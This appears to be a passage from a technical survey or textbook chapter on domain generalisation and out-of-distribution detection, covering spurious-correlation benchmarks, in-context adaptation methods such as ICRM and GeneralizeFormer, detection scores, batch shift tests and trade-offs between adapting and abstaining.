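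Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar condition, that the misleading correlation must reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues examined widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line.

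Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients in its training data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It would also score well at a test hospital that supplied X-rays of mostly treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

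Salaudeen and colleagues also attribute ERM's success on the benchmarks to this fault. That can only be part of the explanation. The original Colored MNIST does reverse its misleading correlation, yet invariant risk minimisation did no better than ERM there with settings chosen on the training domains. Better benchmarks would expose models that rely on spurious features but would not by themselves make the specialised methods work.

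Benchmarks with accuracy on the line remain useful for measuring other things, such as how well a model copes with fog or a new camera. According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and colleagues advise choosing tests without this pattern to measure resistance to spurious correlations. They also advise against averaging over datasets, which can hide important differences, and suggest drawing inspiration from events that change many correlations at once, such as a pandemic.

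The absence of the pattern does not prove that a benchmark is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the correlation or make it negative. A model may use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, and those features can cause errors when their values change in a new domain. Anyone who finds a negative correlation therefore still has to check its cause.

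A positive correlation can also hide failures within the test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches the shifted data for groups of examples that do not follow the line. On widely used benchmarks, they found groups in which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse, and some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search could turn up some of these examples by chance, but the size of the groups and the similarity in meaning among their members make chance a less likely explanation.

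## From 2023: Adapting through examples in the model's context

CLIP copes with sketches largely because its training data included sketches. Large language models can also use information in the prompt to handle something new. For example, given a list of countries and their capitals that ends with the name of another country, a model will usually continue with that country's capital. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

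Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to domain generalisation in *Context is Environment*. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), feeds a series of unlabelled inputs from one domain into a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The transformer predicts each input's label from that input and the ones before it.

### Predicting each label from the inputs before it

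The training loop has four steps:

1. Choose a training domain at random and draw $t$ labelled examples from it.
2. Arrange the inputs in a sequence, $x_1,\dots,x_t$.
3. Predict the label of each $x_j$ from $x_j$ itself and its context, $c_j=(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$. The first input has no context.
4. Update the network $h$ to reduce the total loss, $\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;c_j),\,y_j\big)$.

At test time, the model receives inputs from a new domain one at a time and adds each one to the context for the next. The context never includes labels, even during training.

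ICRM trains with every context length from zero to $t-1$, so it can also handle a new user's first input. ARM-CML, the version of adaptive risk minimisation with a context network, always trains with a full batch. It also summarises the batch in a single average vector, which is the same for every input it has to classify. A transformer instead uses attention, which computes a different weighted average for each input. In simplified form, the information it extracts for $x_j$ is

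$$\sum_{i<j} a_i\,v(x_i),\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp\big(q(x_j)\cdot k(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{l<j}\exp\big(q(x_j)\cdot k(x_l)\big)}$$

where training determines the functions $q$, $k$ and $v$. In the earlier example, four of a writer's 50 characters were 2s without loops, so they make up 8% of a plain average. Attention can put nearly all the weight on these four when the current character might be a "2", and on other characters when it might be a "7".

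Gupta and colleagues give the example of counting how many numbers in the context are larger than the current one, which a short averaged summary of the context cannot do. The contexts {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have a mean of 3, but if the current number is 1.5, the correct count is one for the first and two for the second. A longer summary vector could distinguish them, but to be exact in every case it needs at least as many entries as the context has inputs. An approximate count needs far fewer, so the example does not prove that averaging loses much in practice.

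### From the pooled predictor to the domain's own

The theory concerns an ideal predictor trained on unlimited data. With no context, it makes the same predictions as ordinary training (ERM) on inputs like those in the training domains. As the context from a training domain grows, its loss approaches that of the best predictor for that domain:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$, $C_t$ is the context and $E$ is the domain. The proof assumes that a long enough context reveals everything about the domain that matters for the label, much as Lemma 9 requires for marginal transfer. Under further conditions, the prediction improves with every context input, including the first.

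For new domains, Gupta and colleagues analyse a case with two classes, each with inputs that follow a bell curve. Unlabelled inputs show where the two clusters are, but not which label belongs to which cluster. One can choose the assignment that most resembles a training domain.

In one version of the made-up blood-cell task, a training patient's lymphocytes cluster around 6 and the other cells around 2. If a new patient's clusters are at 52 and 56, the closer match to the training patient still has lymphocytes as the higher cluster. This rule works however far the readings shift, provided the clusters stay in the same order. It would mislabel nearly every cell in a patient whose lymphocytes were the lower cluster. By the theorem, some in-context algorithm can do this matching, but a transformer trained with ICRM is not guaranteed to find that algorithm.

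Context can also help a model learn a stable rule that it could not learn from single inputs. Suppose a pupil's test score is $x_1+\mu_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ is the pupil's hours of study and $\mu_2$ is the average family income at the school. The pupil's own family income, $x_2$, has no effect. If all the variances are 1 and study and income have a correlation of 0.5 within each school, Gupta and colleagues' formula gives an ordinary linear model of $0.71x_1+0.57x_2$. This model uses the pupil's income in place of the school's average. If it also had the average as an input, it would learn the true rule, which holds in every school. In their analysis the averages are given, whereas ICRM would have to extract them from the context.

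### How much of the gain comes from context

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image collections, with five random hyperparameter settings per method and three repetitions. The table shows average accuracy in percent with 0, 25 and 100 unlabelled context images. ERM does not use context. In the last row, each training sequence mixes images from all the domains.

| Method | New writers (FEMNIST) | Rotated digits | Tumours, new hospital | New corruptions (Tiny ImageNet-C) |
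|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.3 | 94.2 | 68.6 | 31.8 |
| Tent | 78.1 / 77.9 / 83.3 | 94.1 / 88.0 / 94.3 | 67.9 / 81.8 / 89.4 | 31.7 / 1.6 / 2.1 |
| ARM-CML | 49.5 / 83.9 / 84.6 | 36.5 / 94.2 / 95.5 | 61.2 / 59.5 / 59.7 | 30.8 / 31.0 / 31.0 |
| ICRM | 78.7 / 87.2 / 87.8 | 93.6 / 96.1 / 96.2 | 92.0 / 90.7 / 90.8 | 38.3 / 39.2 / 39.2 |
| ICRM, mixed domains | 77.6 / 81.1 / 80.9 | 88.9 / 92.6 / 92.7 | 92.9 / 90.7 / 90.7 | 38.4 / 39.3 / 39.3 |

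With 25 or more context images, ICRM had the highest average accuracy of the four main methods on every collection, but the source of its lead differed between collections.

On handwriting, ICRM's lead over ERM comes from context. ICRM is slightly worse than ERM on a writer's first character, but its accuracy rises 8.5 points with the first 25 characters and only 0.6 with the next 75. Training on sequences that mix writers removes most of this gain, so the model needs sequences from single writers to learn to use context. On rotated digits, the gain from context is smaller, at 2.6 points.

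ICRM's advantage over ARM on handwriting is less certain. Gupta and colleagues report 70.6% for ICRM and 58.8% for ARM-CML for the worst writer. But in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, ARM-CML scored 70.9% for the worst writer and 86.4% on average, close to ICRM on both measures.

On tumours and corrupted images, ICRM has most or all of its lead over ERM without any context. On tumours, it leads by 23.4 points without seeing any other images from the new hospital, and adding context lowers its accuracy by about a point. On corrupted images, 6.5 points of its 7.4-point lead are present without context. On both datasets, training on mixed domains works equally well. Adaptation to the domain therefore cannot explain these gains.

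The theory does not explain them either, since it equates ICRM without context with ERM, but it does not rule them out, because two predictors can agree on the training hospitals and disagree on a new one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning to pick out related images in the context gives the network better features. The transformer alone does not seem to be the cause, since the same architecture trained with ERM and no context scored 50.1% on tumours, no better than guessing, and 29.7% on corrupted images.

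The training set-up could be part of the explanation. For these two collections, Gupta and colleagues say they froze the pretrained network's batch-normalisation layers before training ICRM, but they do not say whether they did so for the other methods. These layers matter on tumour slides, where replacing their stored statistics raised accuracy by 18 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests. ERM's tumour score also has a standard error of 7.8 points. On corrupted images, the ERM baseline looks weak, since Zhang and colleagues' ERM scored 41.9% with the same numbers of training and test corruptions, more than ICRM's 39.2%.

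Tent's collapse on corrupted images may have a similar cause, because Gupta and colleagues ran it with ten update steps per batch instead of the usual one. Their results are good evidence that context helps with handwriting, but do not show that ICRM adapts to new hospitals or new kinds of corruption.

### When context can help at all

The two conditions from Müller and colleagues help explain this pattern. A batch helps an ideal predictor only if it reveals more about the domain than the single input does, and if the domain still matters for the label once the input is known. Handwriting meets both conditions, because one character reveals little about its writer and an ambiguous character can have different labels for different writers. In contrast, a single blurred photograph of a train is usually enough to reveal the blur, and the blur does not change the correct label.

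Covariate shift never meets the second condition. Context helps under what Müller and colleagues call source component shift, where the domain affects both the inputs and their relation to the label. But a network far from ideal can still benefit from a batch under covariate shift. Tent, for example, gained more than 21 points on the tumour slides.

To check the conditions in practice, Müller and colleagues train five models. Three predict the label. One uses the input alone, one adds a set of other inputs from the same domain, and one instead adds the true domain. The other two predict the domain from the input, with and without the set. Comparing the models' accuracy shows whether adding the set makes the domain easier to predict, and whether knowing the domain improves label prediction.

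The paper's first experiment used five artificial domains in which the output rises with the input, although a line through the pooled data slopes down. In a simpler example, one domain centres on an input of 1 and an output of 5, another on 3 and 3, and a third on 5 and 1, with a slope of 1 inside each. An input of 2 then gives an output of 6 in the first domain and 2 in the second. The input alone isn't enough to choose between them, but the average of a few other inputs from the same domain shows which domain it is. The same was true in the experiment, where context greatly reduced the error, including in domains left out of training.

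Context did not help on PACS or OfficeHome. In PACS, a single image was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, and knowing the style did not improve recognition of the object. In OfficeHome, the style was easier to identify from a set of images than from one, but even a model given the true style was no more accurate. This fits the DomainBed results, in which ARM did not beat ERM on these collections.

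Müller and colleagues also predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating each season as a domain. They trained on three seasons and tested on winter. In the familiar seasons, the squared error was 2.09 with context and 2.21 without it. In winter, it rose to about 5.7 with context and 6.1 without it, and results varied enough between runs that the difference between the two winter errors may be noise. The weather on other winter days can be used to detect that the season is too unfamiliar to trust the model, but it does not show how many people cycle in the cold.

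### Turning a batch into new weights

ICRM puts the new inputs in the context of a network with fixed weights. GeneralizeFormer, the 2025 method of Ambekar and colleagues, instead uses a transformer to turn a batch of inputs into new weights for an ordinary image classifier. The transformer receives the features of the batch, the classifier's existing parameters, and the gradient of the entropy loss for each layer. GeneralizeFormer uses this gradient as information about which layers to change, rather than following it directly as Tent would.

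Each training round holds out one training domain at random. The transformer generates a classifier's parameters for a batch of images from that domain without seeing their labels, which are then used to measure how well the classifier works. ARM trains its adaptation in a similar way. In use, the classifier needs no gradient steps.

Accuracy on unseen domains, with batches of 20 images and two sizes of network, was:

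| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-18 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 61.0 | 35.8 |
| Tent, ResNet-18 | 83.9 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 33.7 |
| GeneralizeFormer, ResNet-18 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 |
| Tent, ResNet-50 | 85.2 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 37.1 |
| GeneralizeFormer, ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 78.7 | 71.2 | 49.3 |

GeneralizeFormer beat ERM everywhere, but its average gain fell from 6.0 points with the smaller network to 2.4 with the larger one, as one would expect if the batch mostly compensates for a weak model. With ResNet-50 it averaged 71.9% on the four collections. SWAD, which averages the weights during training and does not adapt, scored almost exactly the same, although in a separate study by Cha and colleagues.

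Adaptation without gradient steps has practical advantages. On PACS, GeneralizeFormer processed a test set in 20 seconds, while Tent took over three minutes. It also kept its accuracy on the training domains above 99%, because it returns to the original parameters for each batch. Its main limitation, according to Ambekar and colleagues, is that it needs several training domains.

### Learning from artificial histories

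Training a model to adapt requires many domains, and real ones are scarce, so Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) generated artificial ones in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. The original TabPFN is a transformer for tables, such as hospital records. It takes a whole table of labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass. After training on millions of synthetic tables, it can handle a real table without further training. This is a different problem from ICRM's because the context is labelled.

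The new version adds time to the synthetic tables. Each table comes from a random causal model, a set of equations in which some variables influence others. A second random model changes the strength of some of these influences from one period to the next, and each row records its period. Helli and colleagues trained the transformer on about 30.7 million such tables so that it would learn to recognise a trend and continue it.

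Suppose the border between two classes was at 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. For the fourth year, a model that ignores time might put it at 2, and one trained only on the latest year would put it at 3. A model that continues the trend would put it at 4. This last model uses no data from the fourth year, labelled or unlabelled, so it is doing domain generalisation to a future domain.

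On eight synthetic datasets, the new model's accuracy in later periods was 75.4%, compared with 66.5% for the strongest alternative. On ten real datasets, it was 73.6% compared with 71.2%. The chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was nearly the same on the real data, at 82.2% compared with 82.0%. The new model's confidence was more accurate on both kinds of data. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on real data partly to real shifts being milder and more complex than the synthetic ones.

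*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares the two versions of TabPFN on other data. On three datasets where the shift did little harm to the standard version, the drift-resilient version's accuracy differed from the standard version's by −3.4, +0.1 and −0.2 points. Training for drift can therefore lower accuracy when there is little drift to correct. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), developers of such models still generally assume that training and test rows come from the same distribution.

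### Unlabelled examples in language models

A language model's prompt can contain labelled demonstrations, such as sentences that an annotator has already rated. The ratings can reveal how that annotator judges even if every annotator rated the same sentences, whereas the sentences alone could not. A prompt can also contain written facts about the domain. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark for learning new knowledge from supplied text, presents this as an alternative to fine-tuning a model for each domain. Success with either kind of prompt does not show that a language model can adapt as ICRM does, from unlabelled inputs alone.

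Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, studied a mixture, in which the context has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They prove that a four-layer transformer can carry out a version of a standard clustering algorithm, expectation–maximisation:

1. Estimate the average input of each class from the labelled examples.
2. Use these averages to estimate how likely each unlabelled input is to belong to each class.
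3. Move each class average towards the inputs that probably belong to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, writing the new averages into the context each time.

Suppose the only labelled examples are one cell of each type, with values of 3 and 7. The border between the types starts at the midpoint, 5. If the unlabelled cells cluster around 2 and 6, the averages for the two types move towards these values and the border moves towards 4.

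Liu and Yang prove that, with $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled examples, the error above the best possible shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N+\mathrm{poly}(M)}$, where $\mathrm{poly}(M)$ grows as a power of $M$. In general, no classifier that uses only the labelled examples can achieve a faster rate than $1/\sqrt N$. In their experiments, the trained transformers beat the best possible classifier limited to labelled examples.

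However, these transformers were trained for this purpose on artificial data, and the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution. The work shows that a transformer can extract information from unlabelled context, but not that existing language models do so when the domain changes. Other methods have a language model label the new inputs and then use the labelled inputs as demonstrations. Liu and Yang object that these demonstrations inherit the model's errors, a problem Tent also has.

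Direct evidence from real domains seems sparse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, giving the model unrated reviews by the same person raised accuracy by about one point, after training that included such reviews.

Some evidence also suggests that language models make poor use of what they extract from a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested models on prompts that give words new meanings. Open-weight models often represented the new meanings internally but had trouble using them to predict the next word or solve a further task. The strongest commercial reasoning models tested on the further task were also unreliable. The study did not test domain shift, but its results suggest that a language model could represent an unfamiliar writer's habits without adjusting its predictions to them.

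## Detecting shifted inputs, and how that differs from coping with them

Generalisation and adaptation both aim to give the right label in a new domain, so neither helps with an input whose class was absent from training, such as the bicycle in the earlier driving example. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system withholds the label if the score is too high.

### Scoring a single input

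A detector computes a score $S(x)$ and flags the input if $S(x)\ge\lambda$. Developers can choose the threshold $\lambda$ using familiar data alone, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier gives each class $c$ a raw score $f_c(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

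$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad S_{\text{softmax}}(x)=-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline. They warned against taking the probabilities literally, since their digit classifier assigned an average confidence of 91% to images of random noise. But it usually assigned even higher confidence to real digits, so the ranking was still useful.

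To measure the quality of a ranking, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(S(x_{\text{unfamiliar}})>S(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

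Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax score to detect pictures of scenes given to a classifier trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and reached an AUROC of 95%. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. For a model that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on blogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so 98% of its alarms are false.

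### Energy and distance

Softmax discards some information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 11, 5 and 1 give the same 99.7% confidence as logits of 7, 1 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

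The energies in this example are about −11 and −7, so the second input looks less familiar. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in a pair of real images. A CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was nearly 100% for a familiar photograph and 99% for a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The test used six collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score let through 51% of the unfamiliar ones and the energy score 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the collections of house numbers and textures. How large the improvement looks therefore depends heavily on the measure.

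Fine-tuning the network to give high energy to a large set of unrelated web images reduced the share of unfamiliar inputs let through to 3%. This requires a collection of outliers during training, and the unfamiliar inputs met in use may not resemble them.

A third score uses the features $\phi(x)$ from inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features $\mu_c$ of each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

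$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each departure relative to the usual variation. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a departure of 5 units adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 1 in the second.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the softmax score had an AUROC of 89.9% and the Mahalanobis score had 93.9%. Combining Mahalanobis scores from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring raised the AUROC to 99.1%.

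Model selection is a problem here too. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods, lists Lee and colleagues' paper among those that chose settings using the test images. Lee and colleagues report that their method also works well when tuned without unfamiliar images. No detector in the benchmark was best on every dataset, and detection was often much worse on unfamiliar images that were hard to tell from familiar ones.

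### Testing a whole batch

Each input can look ordinary even when the population has changed. If a clinic starts to receive twice as many elderly patients, for example, no individual patient is unusual. A batch test checks whether a set of new inputs could have come from the training distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to do this. The best overall reused the existing classifier. It runs familiar images and new ones through the classifier and compares the probabilities that each group receives, one class at a time. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

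$$Z=\sup_z\,\lvert F_{\text{familiar}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert$$

If 90% of familiar images but only 70% of new ones get a probability below 0.1 for "dog", then $Z$ is at least 0.2. Ten classes give ten chances of a false alarm, so to keep the overall rate at 5% or less, the test reports a shift only if at least one of the ten p-values is below 0.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of digit images and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often the test detected the shift, in percent.

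| Size of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | 21 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large | 54 | 82 | 96 | 100 |

A batch test cannot show whether a particular input is unfamiliar. It also works less well when only a few inputs have changed, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for such cases.

A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, a classifier trained on objects photographed from one range of angles was just as accurate on photographs from another range, although the detection test correctly reported a shift. The test even found a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digit dataset, where the sixes lean slightly differently.

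One way to find out whether a shift matters is to train a second classifier to tell new images from familiar ones. A person then labels the images it most confidently identifies as new and checks the original model's accuracy on them. In experiments, this still required labels, but only one for every 100 to 1,000 images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on a new dataset from the unlabelled inputs. One of these, ATC, chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs above it matches the model's accuracy on those inputs. For example, if a model is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 90% of those inputs have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of the inputs in a new dataset are above it, the estimated accuracy there is 75%.

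A more general approach learns the relation from examples. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, describe it as follows:

1. Collect many labelled datasets with different shifts, and measure the model's accuracy $a_j$ on each.
2. Summarise how dataset $j$ differs from the training data in a list of numbers $d_j$, such as the distance between average features or the drop in average confidence.
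3. Fit a function $g$ so that $g(d_j)\approx a_j$.
4. For a new unlabelled dataset, compute $d$ and report $g(d)$ as the estimated accuracy.

Most such estimators work for only one model. Pham and colleagues' method, MetaEvaluator, learns from a pool of models so it can adapt quickly to a model outside that pool. They report accurate estimates for image classifiers and for models that translate questions into database queries.

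An estimated accuracy of 75% could lead a hospital to postpone using a model, but it does not show which quarter of the predictions are wrong. It also cannot reveal posterior drift if the inputs stay the same, as when annotators judge the same sentences differently.

### A thousand inputs

The main difference between these approaches is that a generalising or adaptive model succeeds by correctly labelling a familiar class in an unfamiliar form, such as a pedestrian in fog, while a detector succeeds by withholding a label, especially when the true class is unknown.

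Suppose a system receives 600 familiar images, 300 that show familiar classes in a new style, and 100 from unknown classes. An ordinary classifier is right on 90% of the familiar images and 60% of those in the new style, but wrong on all 100 images from unknown classes. It therefore makes $60+120+100=280$ errors on the 1,000 images.

If generalisation raises accuracy on the new style to 70%, the errors fall to 250, and if adaptation raises it to 80%, they fall to 220. In both cases, all 100 unknown images still get a wrong label.

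If we add a detector to the ordinary classifier that flags 5% of familiar images, half of those in the new style and 80% of the unknown ones, the system refuses 260 images. Assuming for simplicity that the detector flags right and wrong answers at the same rate within each kind of image, $57+60+20=137$ errors remain. We could also combine adaptation with a style-tolerant detector that flags only 10% of the images in the new style.

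| Response | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refused | Refused, though the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 720 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalisation | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptation | 780 | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary classifier with detector | 603 | 137 | 260 | 117 |
| Adaptation with the same detector | 633 | 107 | 260 | 147 |
| Adaptation with a style-tolerant detector | 729 | 131 | 140 | 51 |

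The detector halves the wrong answers but also cuts the right ones from 720 to 603. Adaptation gives the most right answers but does nothing about the unknown classes.

The first combination gives 24 fewer wrong answers than the second but refuses 120 more images, so it is better only if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as a refusal. That may be true when diagnosing cancer but not when sorting holiday photographs.

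In practice, detectors based on confidence tend to flag wrong answers more often than right ones, so they are more useful than in this example. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the softmax score separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images, and found an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100.

### When detectors reject what the classifier gets right

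Whether a detector should flag a familiar class in a new style depends on the detector's purpose. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), early work that tested detectors on covariate shift assumed they should flag every shifted image. Later researchers objected that a model should recognise a blurred photo of a dog as a dog. A detector meant to catch mistakes should flag that photo only if the classifier gets it wrong, while one meant to find new classes should never flag it.

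*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test for the second purpose, in which the detector has to separate images of unknown classes from images of familiar classes, including shifted ones. The best existing detectors did much worse on this test, especially when the unknown classes resembled the familiar ones. The paper concludes that these detectors had relied heavily on changes of style, and that older benchmarks did not reveal this because they left out shifted images of familiar classes or counted them as images to flag.

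Zhang, Yang and colleagues built larger versions of the test from ImageNet, which were a significant challenge for every current method. They also found that data augmentation during training improved detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests, probably because a network that has learned to ignore blur or colour is less likely to flag a blurred dog as unfamiliar.

Experiments with video show how severe the conflict can be. Dong and colleagues trained models to recognise seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters, holding out one kind of performer at a time. They took the unknown inputs from a different collection of videos, filmed in kitchens. The table gives percentages for models that use video and sound.

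| Performers held out of training | ERM, accuracy | ERM, detection AUROC | Best detection AUROC of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.9 | 70.6 | 77.6 |
| Animals | 77.5 | 53.6 | 73.1 |
| Cartoon characters | 53.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually scored a cartoon of a familiar action as stranger than a kitchen video. The models had trained on real humans and animals, so the kitchen videos probably looked more like their training data. The ordinary model was still right about more than half of the cartoons, compared with about 14% for guessing. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the kitchen videos would have rejected most of these correct answers.

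Better generalisation did not solve the detection problem. SimMMDG, which separates the features that video and sound share from those specific to each, had the highest accuracy on cartoons (55.8%), but its detection AUROC there was 35.2%, eleven points below that of ordinary training (ERM).

Confidence was more useful for predicting mistakes. On cartoons, the ordinary model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 74% of the time, even though it was worse than chance at telling cartoons from unknown actions.

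### Unknown classes in a batch

Unknown classes also interfere with adaptation, because an adaptive model uses every input in the batch as evidence about the new domain. Suppose a channel in a driving system's network has an average of 6 for familiar objects in fog, but an average of 14 for bicycles, an unknown class. If bicycles make up a quarter of the batch, the batch mean is 8. A pedestrian that produces a value of 7 should count as above average for fog, but normalisation now puts it below average, which makes the system worse at recognising pedestrians.

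Tent reinforces the network's own predictions, so it can also make the network more confident that a bicycle is a motorcycle. A detector that uses confidence is then less likely to flag the bicycle. Methods such as SAR avoid some of this problem by skipping uncertain inputs, but they still learn from unknown objects that the network confidently misclassifies.

One could run the detector first and adapt only to the inputs it accepts. In the example of 1,000 images, unknown classes make up 25% of the unfamiliar images, but only 12% of the unfamiliar images that the ordinary detector accepts. However, the detector also rejects half of the images in the new style, probably those most unlike the training data, so the model would underestimate how much the domain has changed.

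### What no detector can learn

Detectors are hard to train because the training data usually contain no examples of what they must detect. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when a good detector can still be learned. They used the standard definition of learnability, which requires that an algorithm almost always come close to the best possible result when given enough training data. They found a condition that any learnable case must meet and proved that no algorithm can succeed in several settings.

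For example, suppose each input is described by one measurement. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unknown ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If 90% of the inputs in use are unknown, the best rule is to refuse everything above 0.5, which is wrong 5% of the time. If only 10% are unknown, the best rule is to accept everything up to 1, which is also wrong 5% of the time. Each rule is wrong 45% of the time in the other situation. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they look the same in both situations, and collecting more would not help in choosing the rule.

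The difficulty comes from the overlap between 0.5 and 1. Without it, a detector could accept exactly the range that familiar inputs occupy. The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* largely excludes overlap, since it counts a distribution as out-of-distribution only if nearly all of it lies where familiar data almost never occur. Fang and colleagues also point out that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

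In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that the existing theory is too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same amount of training data must be enough for every problem of a given kind, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement.

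For example, suppose familiar inputs lie in bands along a line and unknown ones lie in the gaps between them. A detector could accept any input within a set distance of a training example, and shrink that distance as the data grow. This works once the examples fill the bands and the distance is smaller than the gaps. But if the gaps can be arbitrarily narrow, no single number of examples is enough for every case. A user therefore knows that the detector will eventually work, but not whether it has enough data yet.

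### Training for both, or switching between models

One way to ease the conflict is to learn from the inputs that the system actually receives. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) presents a method, SCONE, that uses unlabelled "wild" data collected in use. It treats these data as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-a-b)\,P_{\text{familiar}}+a\,P_{\text{new style}}+b\,P_{\text{unknown class}}$$

In the example of 1,000 images, $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1. SCONE trains a detector on this mixture while improving the classifier. It keeps the detector's boundary some distance from the familiar data. This margin probably helps because images of familiar classes in a new style tend to lie just outside the familiar region, and a tight boundary around that region would exclude them.

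The paper reports improvements in both generalisation and detection. Because SCONE needs data from the setting where the model will be used, it is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation.

Another way is to use a detector to choose between two models. Müller and colleagues did this on a version of Colored MNIST, with the reversed colours as the new domain. They summarised each batch of images in a vector and measured its distance from the nearest summaries of training batches. If the distance was small, the system used an ordinary model that relies on colour. If it was large, the system switched to one that relies on shape. Accuracy, in percent, was:

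| Model | Familiar domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Shape only | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Choice based on a batch | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Choice based on a single image | 84.0 | 14.0 |

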